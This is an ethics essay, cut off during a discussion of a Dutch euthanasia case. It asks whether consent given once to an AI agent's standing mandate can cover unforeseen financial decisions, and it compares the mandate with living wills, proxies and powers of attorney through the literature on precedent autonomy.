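# Advance directives and powers of attorney as models for consenting to AI agent mandates

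## Consent given once and decisions nobody foresaw

An AI agent pursues a goal for a user by choosing and carrying out actions, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. People now give agents a standing mandate, which is authority granted once, for a period or a class of tasks, without fresh approval of each act. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent for adults in the United States. Meta says that a user shares a goal and Muse helps draw up a plan, then "advances the work on its own", opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Scripps News' *Would you trust AI to control your money?* (2026) lists paying bills, moving money and making financial decisions among the things AI can now do for people.

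The principal is the person who gives an AI agent authority to act in their name. The principal has certain tasks in mind at the start, but over two years other matters come up. A decision is unforeseen if the agent takes it under the mandate but the principal neither described it nor had it in mind when giving the authority. Can the original consent legitimately cover such a decision?

Two older practices face the same question. In an advance directive, a competent person states how others should care for them after they lose the capacity to decide. In a durable power of attorney, a person hands someone else authority to decide, and the authority survives the principal's loss of capacity. The human who holds it is the attorney, who need not be a lawyer. (American statutes mostly call this person an "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.)

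### What makes consent valid

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) takes its standard analysis of consent from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. On this analysis, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to consent, knows enough about what they are agreeing to, and decides voluntarily. The analysis comes mainly from medicine, where there is usually a definite procedure to agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the basic structure as one person consenting to another's doing something to them "under a certain description". A surgeon can describe a planned operation, but nobody can describe an unforeseen decision in advance except in words as general as "whatever my finances need", which makes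 all three conditions harder to meet.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Appel (2024), in *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making*, recounts that until the 1970s courts decided whether people had capacity, and generally found them competent or incompetent for all purposes. Physicians now assess capacity one decision at a time. Loren Roth, Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz surveyed case law and clinical practice in 1977 and found five tests in use. The weakest required only that the patient express a choice, and the strictest that she understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. All five assume that the patient faces a specific choice. On the day someone signs a two-year mandate, an assessor could test only whether she understands what it means to hand over her finances, as most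 adults do. But a principal who understands what it is to have her bills paid might be unable, that same day, to weigh whether to release an injury claim, and the assessment would not have tested for that.

The information condition for consent is the hardest to meet when nobody foresees a decision. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this patient, with her own values, would find pertinent. Each standard is a way of selecting from known facts, so none can guide disclosure about a decision that neither side knows is coming.

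Consent to the unforeseen is not necessarily void. Ethicists generally accept consent to a medical treatment whose side effects science has not yet discovered. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person does not understand everything the other side ought to disclose. Some philosophers also accept consent to experiences that nobody can comprehend beforehand, as long as the person knows how little she understands and still prefers to go ahead. A defender of standing mandates can use these arguments, but they offer limited support. The volunteer in an early drug trial knows which drug she will swallow and is ignorant only of its effects, whereas the principal of an AI agent may not know which act she is authorizing. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* makes understanding which act one is authorizing a condition of valid consent, along with competence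 and voluntariness.

As for voluntariness, most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees, and few people sign up for an AI agent under threat. The difficulty comes later, when consent that someone gave freely in January is still in force in October, though she would now refuse. In medicine, invasive treatment usually becomes illegitimate once the patient changes her mind, whatever she signed, whereas someone who has sold a car cannot undo the sale by changing hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests from this contrast that medical consent is about "ongoing control" as well as authorization. A mandate over money has something of both. The principal may expect to stop the AI agent whenever she likes, as a patient could stop treatment, but cancelling the mandate does not undo the ordinary commercial contracts the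 agent has already made in her name.

Bioethicists usually disapprove of carte blanche, or general consent to whatever the doctor considers appropriate, and urge patients to make decisions as they arise. They do not, however, reject open-ended permission altogether. Since 2018, US federal rules have let people who donate blood in a trial authorize its use in any future trial. The same encyclopedia entry also describes a waiver of the form "decide in my name unless I ask to take over again" as relatively easy to reconcile with autonomy. A standing mandate has nearly the same form. Much then depends on whether the principal knows that a decision is pending, since otherwise they have no occasion to ask.

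### The living will, the proxy and the power of attorney

An instructional directive, or living will, records what the principal wants in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the examples of a patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment in a persistent vegetative state and another who describes himself as a fighter and wants life-sustaining treatment whatever happens. The Uniform Law Commission writes model statutes for state legislatures to enact. The prefatory note to its *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) reports a common complaint that directives dwell on specific treatments and give doctors and family too little guidance when "novel or unexpected situations arise". The drafters responded by adding space to the model form for goals and values. Someone who knows why a patient refused a ventilator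 has a better chance of resolving a question the patient never considered.

A health-care proxy is someone the principal appoints to make medical decisions for them. The proxy's authority typically begins when the patient lacks capacity for the decision at hand, and a patient may lack capacity for one decision while keeping it for others. On the orthodox legal view, the proxy follows the patient's living will if there is one. If there isn't, the proxy uses substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, based on their past decisions and values. The proxy turns to best interests, which means deciding by what is good for the patient, only when too little is known to use substituted judgment or when the patient never had capacity.

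The financial power of attorney covers property and business. The model here is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), by the same commission under its longer name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL). It applies to any written or electronic record that grants someone authority to act in the principal's place. Unless the document provides otherwise, the authority takes effect at once and is durable. An earlier uniform act presumed that the authority was not durable, but the commissioners reversed this because they believed most principals want to avoid a court-appointed guardian.

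In the US, separate statutes govern health-care proxies and financial attorneys. The 2006 act excludes powers to make health-care decisions and leaves them to other state law, and Colorado kept that exclusion when it enacted its version, according to Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021). Because the two fields overlap, the act by default requires a financial attorney to cooperate with whoever makes the medical decisions. A daughter who holds both papers for her mother still draws her authority from two bodies of law with different starting points. An argument that succeeds for a living will may therefore fail for a bank account, so anyone who applies these instruments to AI agents has to specify which one they mean.

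### One household, three decisions

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent a two-year mandate to run her household finances. She connects her bank accounts, email and insurance policies, and instructs it to pay what she owes, deal with the companies and keep costs down. She is competent, nobody has pressured her, and she has read a fair description of the product, so by ordinary standards her consent that day is valid. Three decisions then come up that she had neither described nor thought of.

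- (a) In the eighth month her insurer offers to settle a claim. Accepting brings in money now and ends the claim for good, even if further losses come to light.
- (b) In the fourteenth month she divorces. Her life insurance policy still names her former husband as beneficiary, and the AI agent could change that.
- (c) In the twentieth month a stroke takes away her capacity to manage money. Four months of the mandate remain, and the AI agent could simply carry on.

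The settlement seems to count as household finance on any reading, but she cannot undo it. With the choice of beneficiary, the sums matter less than the nature of the decision, which costs her nothing while she lives and determines who gets the money when she dies. Some people would leave a former spouse on the policy after a divorce for the children's sake, so the answer is less obvious than an outsider might think. An attorney making this choice under a power of attorney would face special rules about scope.

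Carrying on after the stroke involves many decisions, since it includes every payment and renewal from then on. The AI agent may also not detect the stroke, because a principal who wanted to be free of her paperwork sends few messages even in good health, and more silence might be the only sign. She may still be able to choose her own groceries but be unable to weigh a settlement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on directives names stroke among the conditions that can leave a patient with strong new interests that conflict with her old ones.

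### A principal within reach

The main difference between the older models and AI mandates is that a living will takes effect when its author can no longer be asked, while most AI mandates operate when the principal could easily be asked but isn't. This affects how far each older model applies to AI mandates.

| Arrangement | When the authority usually starts | Can the principal decide at that point? |
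|---|---|---|
| Living will | On loss of capacity | No |
| Health-care proxy | On loss of capacity for the decision in hand | No |
| Financial power of attorney | On signing | Usually, until capacity is lost |
| Standing mandate for an AI agent | On activation | Usually, until capacity is lost |

Necessity is part of the case for honoring a living will. The doctor has to act, the patient cannot choose, and her earlier instructions are the closest thing to her own choice. Decisions (a) and (b) involve no such necessity, because the woman could easily read the settlement offer herself. If the AI agent accepts it without asking, the justification has to be the convenience she wanted, which seems a weak reason for closing a claim that she cannot reopen.

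For those two decisions, the financial power of attorney is the closer model. NCCUSL's commentary notes that people use durable powers for convenience while they still have capacity, as well as to plan for losing it. The commissioners also set minimum duties for attorneys because the principal will often be unable to monitor them. Their definition of incapacity includes people of sound mind who cannot manage their affairs because they are missing, in detention or stuck abroad. The law therefore already provides for a principal who is absent but not mentally impaired. However, it treats that person as out of reach, while the woman with a phone in her pocket can still be contacted.

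The principal's ability to look in, object and cancel at any time could also count in favor of the mandate, but her silence shows continuing consent only if she knows what there is to object to. Similarly, *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) allows that a person may authorize a procedure in place of each decision, but denies that a delegation establishes continuing authorization merely by persisting.

Asking her every time also has problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which people wrote standing permission rules for AI agents. Participants chose "ask" for most rules, so they had to make many decisions while the AI agent was working, and they approved many actions outside their original requests. Approval given at the moment of action may be no more carefully considered than approval given two years earlier.

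Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, described the problem early, in a 2024 report. They wrote that accepting terms and conditions at first use "may not cover all cases", because users sometimes do not read the terms or simply take the defaults, and because users of a general-purpose assistant will find it difficult to anticipate the range of later uses and implications at their first interaction. Clearer drafting could fix the first problem but not the second.

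They called for research into ways of respecting a user's autonomy over time without wearing the user out with requests, but did not specify them. In that passage they were mostly concerned with how an assistant might shape a person's preferences and beliefs, and they did not discuss the authority to sign a release or change a beneficiary. Two years later, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) stated more generally, and without hedging, that consent to AI agents cannot be static.

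Five views compete over how far the woman's consent reaches.

- An earlier competent choice keeps its authority, so what she settled while competent still governs after the stroke, a principle that philosophers call precedent autonomy.
- The present person comes first, so whoever acts for her after the stroke should serve the interests she has now, even against her earlier instructions.
- A grant of authority covers the unforeseen, so long as the act falls within the scope and purposes she set, a position close to that of *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), where the AI agent exercises the user's own entitlement on her behalf.
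- Consent reaches only stated limits, which for *Delegation Rights* (2026) means explicit, task-specific and revocable authorization, with additional confirmation for high-risk actions.
- An AI agent cannot hold such a mandate at all, because the role calls for someone who can owe her loyalty and answer to her for a breach.

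## The view that an earlier competent choice keeps its authority

People first argued for giving an earlier choice this kind of authority for dying patients. In *Due Process of Euthanasia* (1969), the Chicago lawyer Luis Kutner proposed and named the living will. Kutner had noticed that the law let a conscious patient refuse treatment, but when a patient could not speak, the doctor had to assume that she wanted to stay alive and risked liability by holding back. He proposed that people limit their consent in advance by stating, in a signed and witnessed document, that their consent to treatment ended if they fell into a vegetative state with no prospect of recovery.

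Kutner compared the arrangement to a trust. In an ordinary trust, a grantor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary on the grantor's terms. In Kutner's version, the property is the patient's body, the patient is both grantor and beneficiary, and the doctor and hospital are the trustees. The patient could revoke the trust at any time while she was able to, and she could not permanently give up that power. If she carried the document with her, doctors should presume that she still meant it. If her later words or actions raised a doubt, they should keep treating her until they had resolved it, because they could still correct the mistake of treating her against her wishes.

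The analogy to trusts makes it less strange that a person's instructions should bind others after she can no longer give any, since trustees routinely work under such instructions. It does not explain why anyone should follow them when the patient now seems to want something else. Kutner hardly needed an explanation, because a patient in a permanent vegetative state wants nothing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin addressed the case of patients with dementia, who still have wants.

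### Autonomy over a whole life

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why anyone should respect a person's choice after concluding that it is bad for her. A common answer is that people generally know their own good better than others do. Dworkin calls this the evidentiary view, because it treats a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser. If it were correct, living wills would carry little weight, because a healthy person has never lived with dementia and her guess about what would be good for her in that condition is poor evidence.

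Dworkin objects that people have a right to make choices that are not evidence of their own good. Many smokers believe they would be better off not smoking, and smoke anyway. A patient may refuse a treatment she knows she needs because she thinks others need it more. Autonomy protects both choices, so it must have some other purpose. For Dworkin, that purpose lies in each person's responsibility for shaping her own life according to her character and convictions. On this "integrity view", a decision matters for its place in the person's life as a whole.

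A living will fits this view well. Someone who refuses to have her life prolonged in dementia is deciding what kind of life she will have had, and she loses part of that decision if others disregard it once she can no longer defend it. On this account, the severely demented patient has no competing autonomy, because she can no longer direct her life by any coherent set of values. Dworkin means a general capacity to run one's life, which a person may have even if she can't administer complicated business affairs.

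Dworkin holds that an earlier decision stands until the person who made it changes it while competent, even if that person now wants something else. His example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he should later ask for one, and who then pleads for blood when his life is in danger. If he is lucid, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, because he has changed his mind. If he is deranged, and would be appalled on recovering to learn that he had received blood, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. He may ask for it just as earnestly, but he lacks the capacity to revoke his earlier decision.

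Dworkin argues that the man's expected regret does not explain the difference, because doctors should honor a lucid plea even when they are confident the patient will regret it tomorrow. That seems right, but the deranged Witness recovers. Most people with dementia do not, so they will never look back and feel wronged. Extending the argument from temporary to permanent incapacity needs more support than these examples give, and Dworkin offered more in a later book, *Life's Dominion* (1993).

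### Margo's interests

The book distinguishes experiential interests from critical ones. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and include enjoying a meal or not being bored. Critical interests concern whether what one values becomes a reality, whether or not one experiences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. Satisfying a woman's childhood interest in playing with dolls would be pointless if she would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor cared about preserving his beautiful wooden boat, his friends can still serve that interest for his sake after he dies.

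Margo was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student, Andrew Firlik, visited her at home and described her in a medical journal. She read mysteries, though her place in the book changed from day to day, and she painted the same picture over and over. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin then imagines that years earlier, when fully competent, Margo had signed a document giving all her property to charity if she developed Alzheimer's, so that none of it could be spent on her care. In other versions, she had refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness, or had even asked to be killed.

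Margo's experiential interests favor keeping her alive and comfortable, but Dworkin argues that her critical interests favor following her directive. In his view, these are still her interests even though she can no longer understand them, because she is the same person who defined them. So both autonomy and beneficence, the duty to do what is good for someone, support following her earlier wish. Dworkin accepts that doctors may find it inhumane to let a happy woman die by refusing her treatment, and may have good reasons to treat her, but he insists that treating her would violate her autonomy.

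Most discussion of Margo concerns the refusal of treatment, but the gift to charity is a more useful example for thinking about mandates over money. Dworkin's 1986 essay already includes a version of it, so he evidently did not mean the argument only for medicine. The example also suggests that the argument protects financial instructions that express a conviction about how one's life should go, such as a woman's decision to give her savings to charity rather than have them spent on her own care. It would be hard to say that her preference for paying the electricity bill by direct debit expresses such a conviction.

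### When a former preference is still hers

Dworkin's argument depends on past interests remaining the patient's own. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser denies that those interests should count at all in a present decision. The philosopher John K. Davis sides with Dworkin but objects that Dworkin never really argues that past interests survive, and has tried to say when they do.

Davis (2002) argues in *The Concept of Precedent Autonomy* that a preference includes the reasons behind it, so the preference ends when those reasons no longer exist. Some reasons hold only while a person has her full mental capacity. Suppose a woman wants to keep her newspaper subscription because she likes arguing with the editorials. Once dementia leaves her unable to follow an editorial, that reason no longer exists and neither does her preference, even though she never cancelled the subscription. But if she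 wants her grandson's school fees paid because he should have an education, her dementia does not remove that reason.

*Surviving Interests and Living Wills* discusses a real case in which a 65-year-old woman was about to have surgery for a clogged artery and knew it could cause a disabling stroke. Her living will asked doctors to let her die if she had no reasonable expectation of recovering from disability, and the day before the operation she told her surgeon to follow it. She had the stroke. Critics of living wills say her interest in avoiding dependence ended when she stopped being able to care about it. Davis replies that losing the capacity to care about something differs from ceasing to care about it, and that the woman had never become indifferent to her independence.

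To support the distinction, Davis imagines a Jehovah's Witness with a new disease that leaves her asleep, with her brain undamaged and no known cure. Her doctor gives her a blood transfusion. A year later someone discovers a cure, and she wakes up outraged. Most people would say the doctor wronged her. If her interest in refusing blood had lapsed while her sleep seemed permanent, the transfusion would have been acceptable when the doctor gave it and become wrong only when the cure arrived, which makes little sense. Davis infers that an interest survives incapacity if the laws of nature don't rule out the person's recovery and she would still affirm the interest if she recovered in the way closest to her actual circumstances.

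Hardly any living patient fails the condition about the laws of nature, so whether an interest survives depends almost entirely on what the patient would affirm, and this can give odd answers. Davis describes a severely demented Scientologist who believes in Scientology as long as he has a lot of contact with other Scientologists. Whether his interest survives then depends on whether he would recover in a hospital that Scientologists run. Davis sees the test's ability to explain why some interests do not survive as a virtue. But the test seems a strange way to protect a man's own values if they can lapse depending on who runs the hospital.

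There is also disagreement about whether autonomy protects surviving interests. Contrary to Davis, *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* holds that respect for autonomy requires others to honor only those former desires that still belong to the patient.

### A right over one's successor

These arguments assume that the patient is the same person who signed the directive. On some theories of personal identity she is not, because too little memory and personality connect her to the signer. Dworkin concedes that if identity does not survive dementia, he would have to give up many of his conclusions. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in their 1990 book *Deciding for Others*, offer a separate ground for the directive's authority that does not depend on identity surviving.

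For Buchanan and Brock, the authority of the earlier choice depends on what the patient has become. If the disease has left a new person in the old one's place, the old one has no more right to run the new person's affairs than a stranger has. If the being who remains is no longer a person, the earlier person has "something like a property right" over it, much as people have a say over what happens to their own corpses. Buchanan had taken a similar position two years earlier in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, arguing that when neurological damage destroys some of the preconditions for being a person, there is no new person whose life competes with the former patient's wishes.

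The comparison with a corpse is the weak point, because a corpse feels nothing and a severely demented patient may still enjoy music. In *Authority without identity*, Persad (2018) goes further than Buchanan and Brock. He argues that the earlier individual keeps rights over her body because she lived in it first, even if the individual living in it now has full moral status. He points out that a dead donor's wishes about her organs still count, though she no longer occupies her body. He admits that some of his conclusions are hard to accept, including that such rights could justify causing a person's death against her will.

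Neither version gives much support to a mandate over money. The woman in the running example will almost certainly still be a person after her stroke, so Buchanan and Brock's right would never arise. Persad's argument concerns rights that come from having lived in a body, so it doesn't extend to a bank account. People do control property after death, but they do it through a will, which must specify who gets what.

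### Where the directive gives out

When a directive does not cover a decision, the orthodox view puts substituted judgment, or deciding as the patient would have, ahead of her best interests. Its defenders argue that respect for autonomy outranks beneficence, and that deciding as she would have still respects her autonomy. If they are right, her authority extends well beyond what she wrote down.

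Dworkin rejects that last step. He cites a case in which a family persuaded a judge to end a patient's care because the man had been vigorous and loved physical activity. Dworkin says this may help show what was in the man's interests, but it has nothing to do with his right to autonomy, because he had not decided anything. The point of autonomy is to let people make their own lives, and a relative who works out which choice best fits someone's character is making part of that life for them. An appeal to precedent autonomy therefore needs "an actual past decision contemplating the circumstances" the patient is now in.

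Read strictly, Dworkin's requirement rules out precedent autonomy for every unforeseen decision, a striking result given that he is the argument's best-known defender. One could relax the requirement a little, since nobody contemplates circumstances in every detail. A patient who refused all ventilators has surely refused a model that came out after she signed. An earlier choice can cover new instances of a kind of thing its author considered. It is harder to say how broad that kind may be, for example when an instruction is as general as "Keep costs down". Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, observes that a very specific directive may not match what actually happens, while a very general one is difficult to interpret.

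Settled values apply to more situations than specific instructions do, including ones nobody imagined, but they only provide reasons for deciding one way rather than another. Suppose the woman has always put her children's security before everything else. On Davis's account, that interest can survive a stroke, and someone deciding for her afterwards ought to give it weight. It does not follow that she authorized whatever the AI agent does to serve it. Two people who both know how much she cares about her children could disagree about whether to take the insurer's money, and they could not tell from her values which choice she had agreed to.

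A defender might say that the decision she made was to hand over decisions. Wrigley describes an "extension view" of precedent autonomy, on which people's right to govern themselves extends to their future selves, and a proxy's decisions extend the autonomy of whoever appointed the proxy. On this view, a principal need not foresee the question as long as she chose who would answer it. This is a serious argument for appointing someone, but it relies on the authority of the person appointed. The scope of that authority has to come from the terms of the appointment, not from Dworkin's reasons for honoring a considered choice about how one's life should go.

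### The three decisions

Very little of this supports accepting the insurer's settlement in the eighth month. The woman never considered whether to give up claims for later losses in exchange for money now, and her instruction to keep costs down was about running a household cheaply. She might prefer losing money to living with an open dispute, or prefer fighting an insurer for years to letting it off. If she had written down either preference, the AI agent would have some guidance. Instead it has only her general wish for thrift, which could favor taking the money or holding out for more.

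The life insurance policy is different because it involves a specific earlier choice, which counts against the AI agent. When the woman named her husband as beneficiary, she decided who should have the money when she died, and the mandate contains no decision to replace him. Anyone who believes that an earlier competent choice keeps its authority should therefore begin by leaving his name on the policy. Davis's point about reasons complicates this. If the woman named him because he was her husband, the divorce may have ended the preference, but if she named him because he would be raising the children, it probably did not. The form is unlikely to record her reason.

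The woman's case becomes the kind this argument was made for only if her stroke is severe. If she can no longer manage money but still directs her life by her own values, she keeps what Dworkin calls contemporary autonomy, and he would not let the mandate override what she now says. If she has lost that general capacity too, the question is whether she ever decided that the AI agent should carry on in that event. By Dworkin's standard she did not, because she chose two years for convenience and gave no thought to a stroke. By Davis's standard, some of her instructions may still hold. She wanted the mortgage paid so that she could keep her home, which is still a good reason. But if she wanted costs kept down to save for a year of travel, the stroke may have removed that reason, and an AI agent that went on economizing could turn down home care to save for a trip she will never take.

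Dworkin's argument would better support a different mandate, such as an instruction to pay her disabled brother's rent from her savings whatever happened to her. In writing it, she would have foreseen her own incapacity and made a decision about something that mattered to her. The argument would then support continuing the payments, even if she later became upset at seeing the money go.

### While she can still change her mind

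The woman is competent during the first two decisions, so precedent autonomy does not let her earlier wishes override her current ones. Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness, who had signed a document refusing transfusions, gets one when he asks for it while lucid. Similarly, a principal who tells an AI agent in January to refuse any later request for a higher spending limit can overrule that instruction in June. She can do so even if she is only giving in to temptation, since Dworkin counts at least some lapses of that sort as exercises of autonomy. The earlier wish loses its authority whether or not the AI agent has heard about the change. If the woman tells her sister in the seventh month that she means to fight the insurer, that is enough to end the authority of any earlier wish to settle, because she is still competent when she changes her mind.

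Often nothing will have prompted her to change her mind, so her earlier decisions stand. An AI agent that has clear instructions to pay the rent does not need to ask every month whether she still wants it paid, and precedent autonomy is hardly needed to justify this. On a question she never considered, her past can provide only evidence of what she would say. Kutner wanted doctors who were in doubt about a silent patient to keep treating her, so that they could still correct a mistake. An AI agent in doubt about a settlement can message the woman and leave the offer unsigned until she replies.

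People may be able to bind themselves more firmly in financial matters than in medical ones. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent to the use of one's body is always revocable, because it exists partly to protect bodily integrity, and sees good reason to think that different norms govern property. If so, the woman might be unable to revoke some of her financial agreements. That would help an insurer who already holds a signed settlement, but the AI agent would still need to determine whether she had agreed to sign one.

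## The view that the present person comes first

Dworkin holds that a person who is still lucid can overrule anything she wrote earlier. His critics want to extend some of that protection to people who have lost the capacity to run their own lives. They think whoever decides for such a person should attend mainly to how she is now, even if she once asked for something else. They give four separate arguments, only some of which depend on the person having lost capacity.

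### Deciding for the patient in the room

Dresser (1986) argued in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* that American courts had been so concerned with incompetent patients' self-determination that they neglected their present well-being. An incompetent patient can no longer value having once made a choice, so she gains nothing when others follow it, and following it may harm her. A competent person whose idea of a good life changes can take the change into account in her next decision, but an incompetent patient can't make that decision, so others may hold her to preferences that no longer suit her.

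Like Dworkin, Dresser criticizes the case of the vigorous man, Earle Spring. Spring was 78, senile but fully conscious, and doctors testified that he could live for five years on dialysis. The highest court in Massachusetts let his family stop the treatment because his wife and son said he would have wanted that. Yet he had accepted dialysis while apparently still competent, and according to press reports he had told his nurses he wanted to live. He had also fought the procedure at times, and staff had to sedate him heavily for it. Dresser thinks the evidence strongly suggested that treatment would serve his existing interests, although his resistance makes that less clear than she implies.

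Dresser proposes replacing past preferences with a "present best interests" standard, under which observers try to find out how the patient experiences her life. To assess pain, they might look for guarding, bracing, rubbing, grimacing and sighing, which two researchers had already built into a scoring system. In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, a 2004 paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, Dresser acknowledges that this standard has risks, because healthy people may undervalue life with a disability and relatives tend to underestimate how good an elderly patient's life is.

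Dresser accepts that competent people have an interest in controlling their later care, and that this interest can outlast their competence. But she gives it less weight than a choice about treatment now, because someone writing a directive lacks up-to-date information, her interests may change, and she might choose differently when faced with the actual decision. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concludes only that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she also justifies limits on directives by appealing to society's duties to people with disabilities.

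Dworkin replies that a person's critical interests, which concern what she values, remain hers and can still be satisfied after she has forgotten them. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh adds that losing one's values to dementia differs from changing one's mind, an argument that Wijsbek and Nys (2022) take up in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. Saul revoked his old values when he became Paul, whereas a person with dementia has revoked nothing, and her values have only "disappeared beyond the horizon". This is a good answer to anyone who treats dementia as a change of mind, but it doesn't show that following the old values benefits the patient. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* rejects the claim that following the directive is best for a contented patient, but allows that respect for her may still require it.

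### Values without the means to act on them

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that autonomy matters, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) she disputes Dworkin's claims that people with dementia cannot form new critical interests and that they lack the capacity for autonomy. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on directives divides that capacity into the ability to value something and the ability to work out how to act on what one values. Alzheimer's disease often destroys the second ability before the first. For example, a woman may once have valued independence so highly that she refused to have her life prolonged with dementia. She may now no longer care about independence but still value her family, although she is too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks the values the woman still holds should guide her care, and whoever decides for her should do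 the planning she can't.

On Dworkin's account, this woman no longer directs her life, so her earlier values prevail. But he gives mildly demented patients a right to autonomy if their choices are reasonably stable and fit the rest of their lives. He and Jaworska therefore disagree mainly about people in the middle stages of dementia, where Jaworska's argument seems better. A paralyzed man who relies on other people's hands still directs his own life, and it is hard to see why relying on other people's memory should disqualify someone. However, Jaworska's argument applies to a patient's values, not to every passing wish, and someone has to distinguish the two in a patient who may be unable to explain herself.

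### Choosing without settled values

Seana Shiffrin requires even less capacity for a person's present choices to count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her 2004 response to Dworkin holds that a key point of autonomy is to let people control their own experiences through their choices. Someone who can no longer say what matters in her life may still refuse a bath or insist on a particular cardigan. On Shiffrin's view, others have reason to protect that exercise of will as long as the person is capable of it, and the person's present choices can override earlier ones.

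A defender of Dworkin can agree that such choices matter but hold that choices expressing a person's values matter far more, so the earlier person's values would take priority in a conflict. That is plausible if the present preference is faint or changes by the hour, but harder to accept when carrying out the earlier wish means overpowering someone who resists. Some legislators evidently shared this concern. Dresser notes that many of the living-will statutes in force in 1986 let people revoke their documents by speaking or by damaging the paper, whatever their mental state and without having to show a considered reason.

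### Whether she is still the same person

Dresser's more radical argument draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that personal identity comes in degrees and depends on how strongly memories, intentions, beliefs and desires connect a person's earlier and later selves. If dementia breaks nearly all of those connections, the patient may be a different person from the one who signed the directive. In that case, Dresser sees no particular reason why the signer, rather than anyone else, should decide what happens to the patient.

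One of Parfit's own examples concerns property and a man in good health. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever asks for it. Parfit suggests she could plausibly think that the older man who asks cannot release her from her promise to the younger one. Dresser wonders whether that promise should bind her when her present husband has a strong interest in keeping the land.

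David DeGrazia objected in 1999 that someone who loses the properties of a person need not cease to exist, because we might essentially be conscious minds of some simpler kind rather than persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that on a psychological account of identity, a change drastic enough to destroy personhood might well produce a new individual anyway. Wijsbek and Nys avoid that reply by basing the identity of human beings on biology. On their account, a severely demented patient is no longer the person she was, but she is still the same individual, the one she worried about when she wrote her directive.

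Jeff McMahan's weaker argument does not require that anyone cease to exist. He argues that prudential concern, the special concern people have for their own past and future, should weaken as the psychological connections between two stages of a life weaken. A healthy woman and the severely demented woman she becomes would then have little reason for prudential concern about each other, and the earlier woman's interests would not remain important interests of the later one. DeGrazia objected in 2005 that the earlier woman can strengthen the connection by seeing the demented years as a true part of her life story. But this would make rational concern for one's future partly a matter of choice. As Jaworska points out, working someone else's life into my own story doesn't give me prudential concern for them.

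McMahan himself puts the present patient first only if she is still a person, in which case her rights protect her from her earlier self's wishes. If she is not, he sides with the earlier self, because that self was rational and autonomous and its interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, finds his conclusions remarkably similar to Dworkin's. Jaworska replies that a patient's interest in staying alive can outweigh even a serious earlier interest in how her life story ends, since a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

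### A Dutch directive and the woman it described

In April 2016 a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, relying on a written directive. Wijsbek and Nys give the woman the pseudonym Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When doctors diagnosed her in 2012, she asked in writing to be euthanized at a time when she was "still passably conscious and no longer able to remain at home with my husband". In 2015 she changed this to "when I deem the time is right", but repeated that she definitely did not want to go into an institution. She had also signed a standard clause accepting the risk that a doctor might act on the request after she had changed her mind.

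The 2015 wording suggests that she expected to ask for euthanasia herself. The translation in Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, ends with her trusting that euthanasia would follow "at my request" once her quality of life was low enough. She may have written this because a geriatrician had told her that the Dutch medical association then required patients to confirm their wish shortly before euthanasia.

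Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, against her stated wishes. She wandered the corridors at night, banging on doors and looking for her husband, and she hit and bit staff who intervened. She told them up to twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether to help her die, she said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times in all, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes. Two independent physicians, the care team and the family agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive had been met.

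Arends put a sedative in Mrs. Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. As Arends later injected the drugs, Mrs. Cornel half rose. Drawing on the review committee's report, Miller, Dresser and Kim (2018) write in *Advance Euthanasia Directives in the Spotlight* that relatives restrained her. Wijsbek and Nys, who had the later court records, write that her son-in-law gently laid her back. An anesthetist supported Arends's view that the movement was a reflex.

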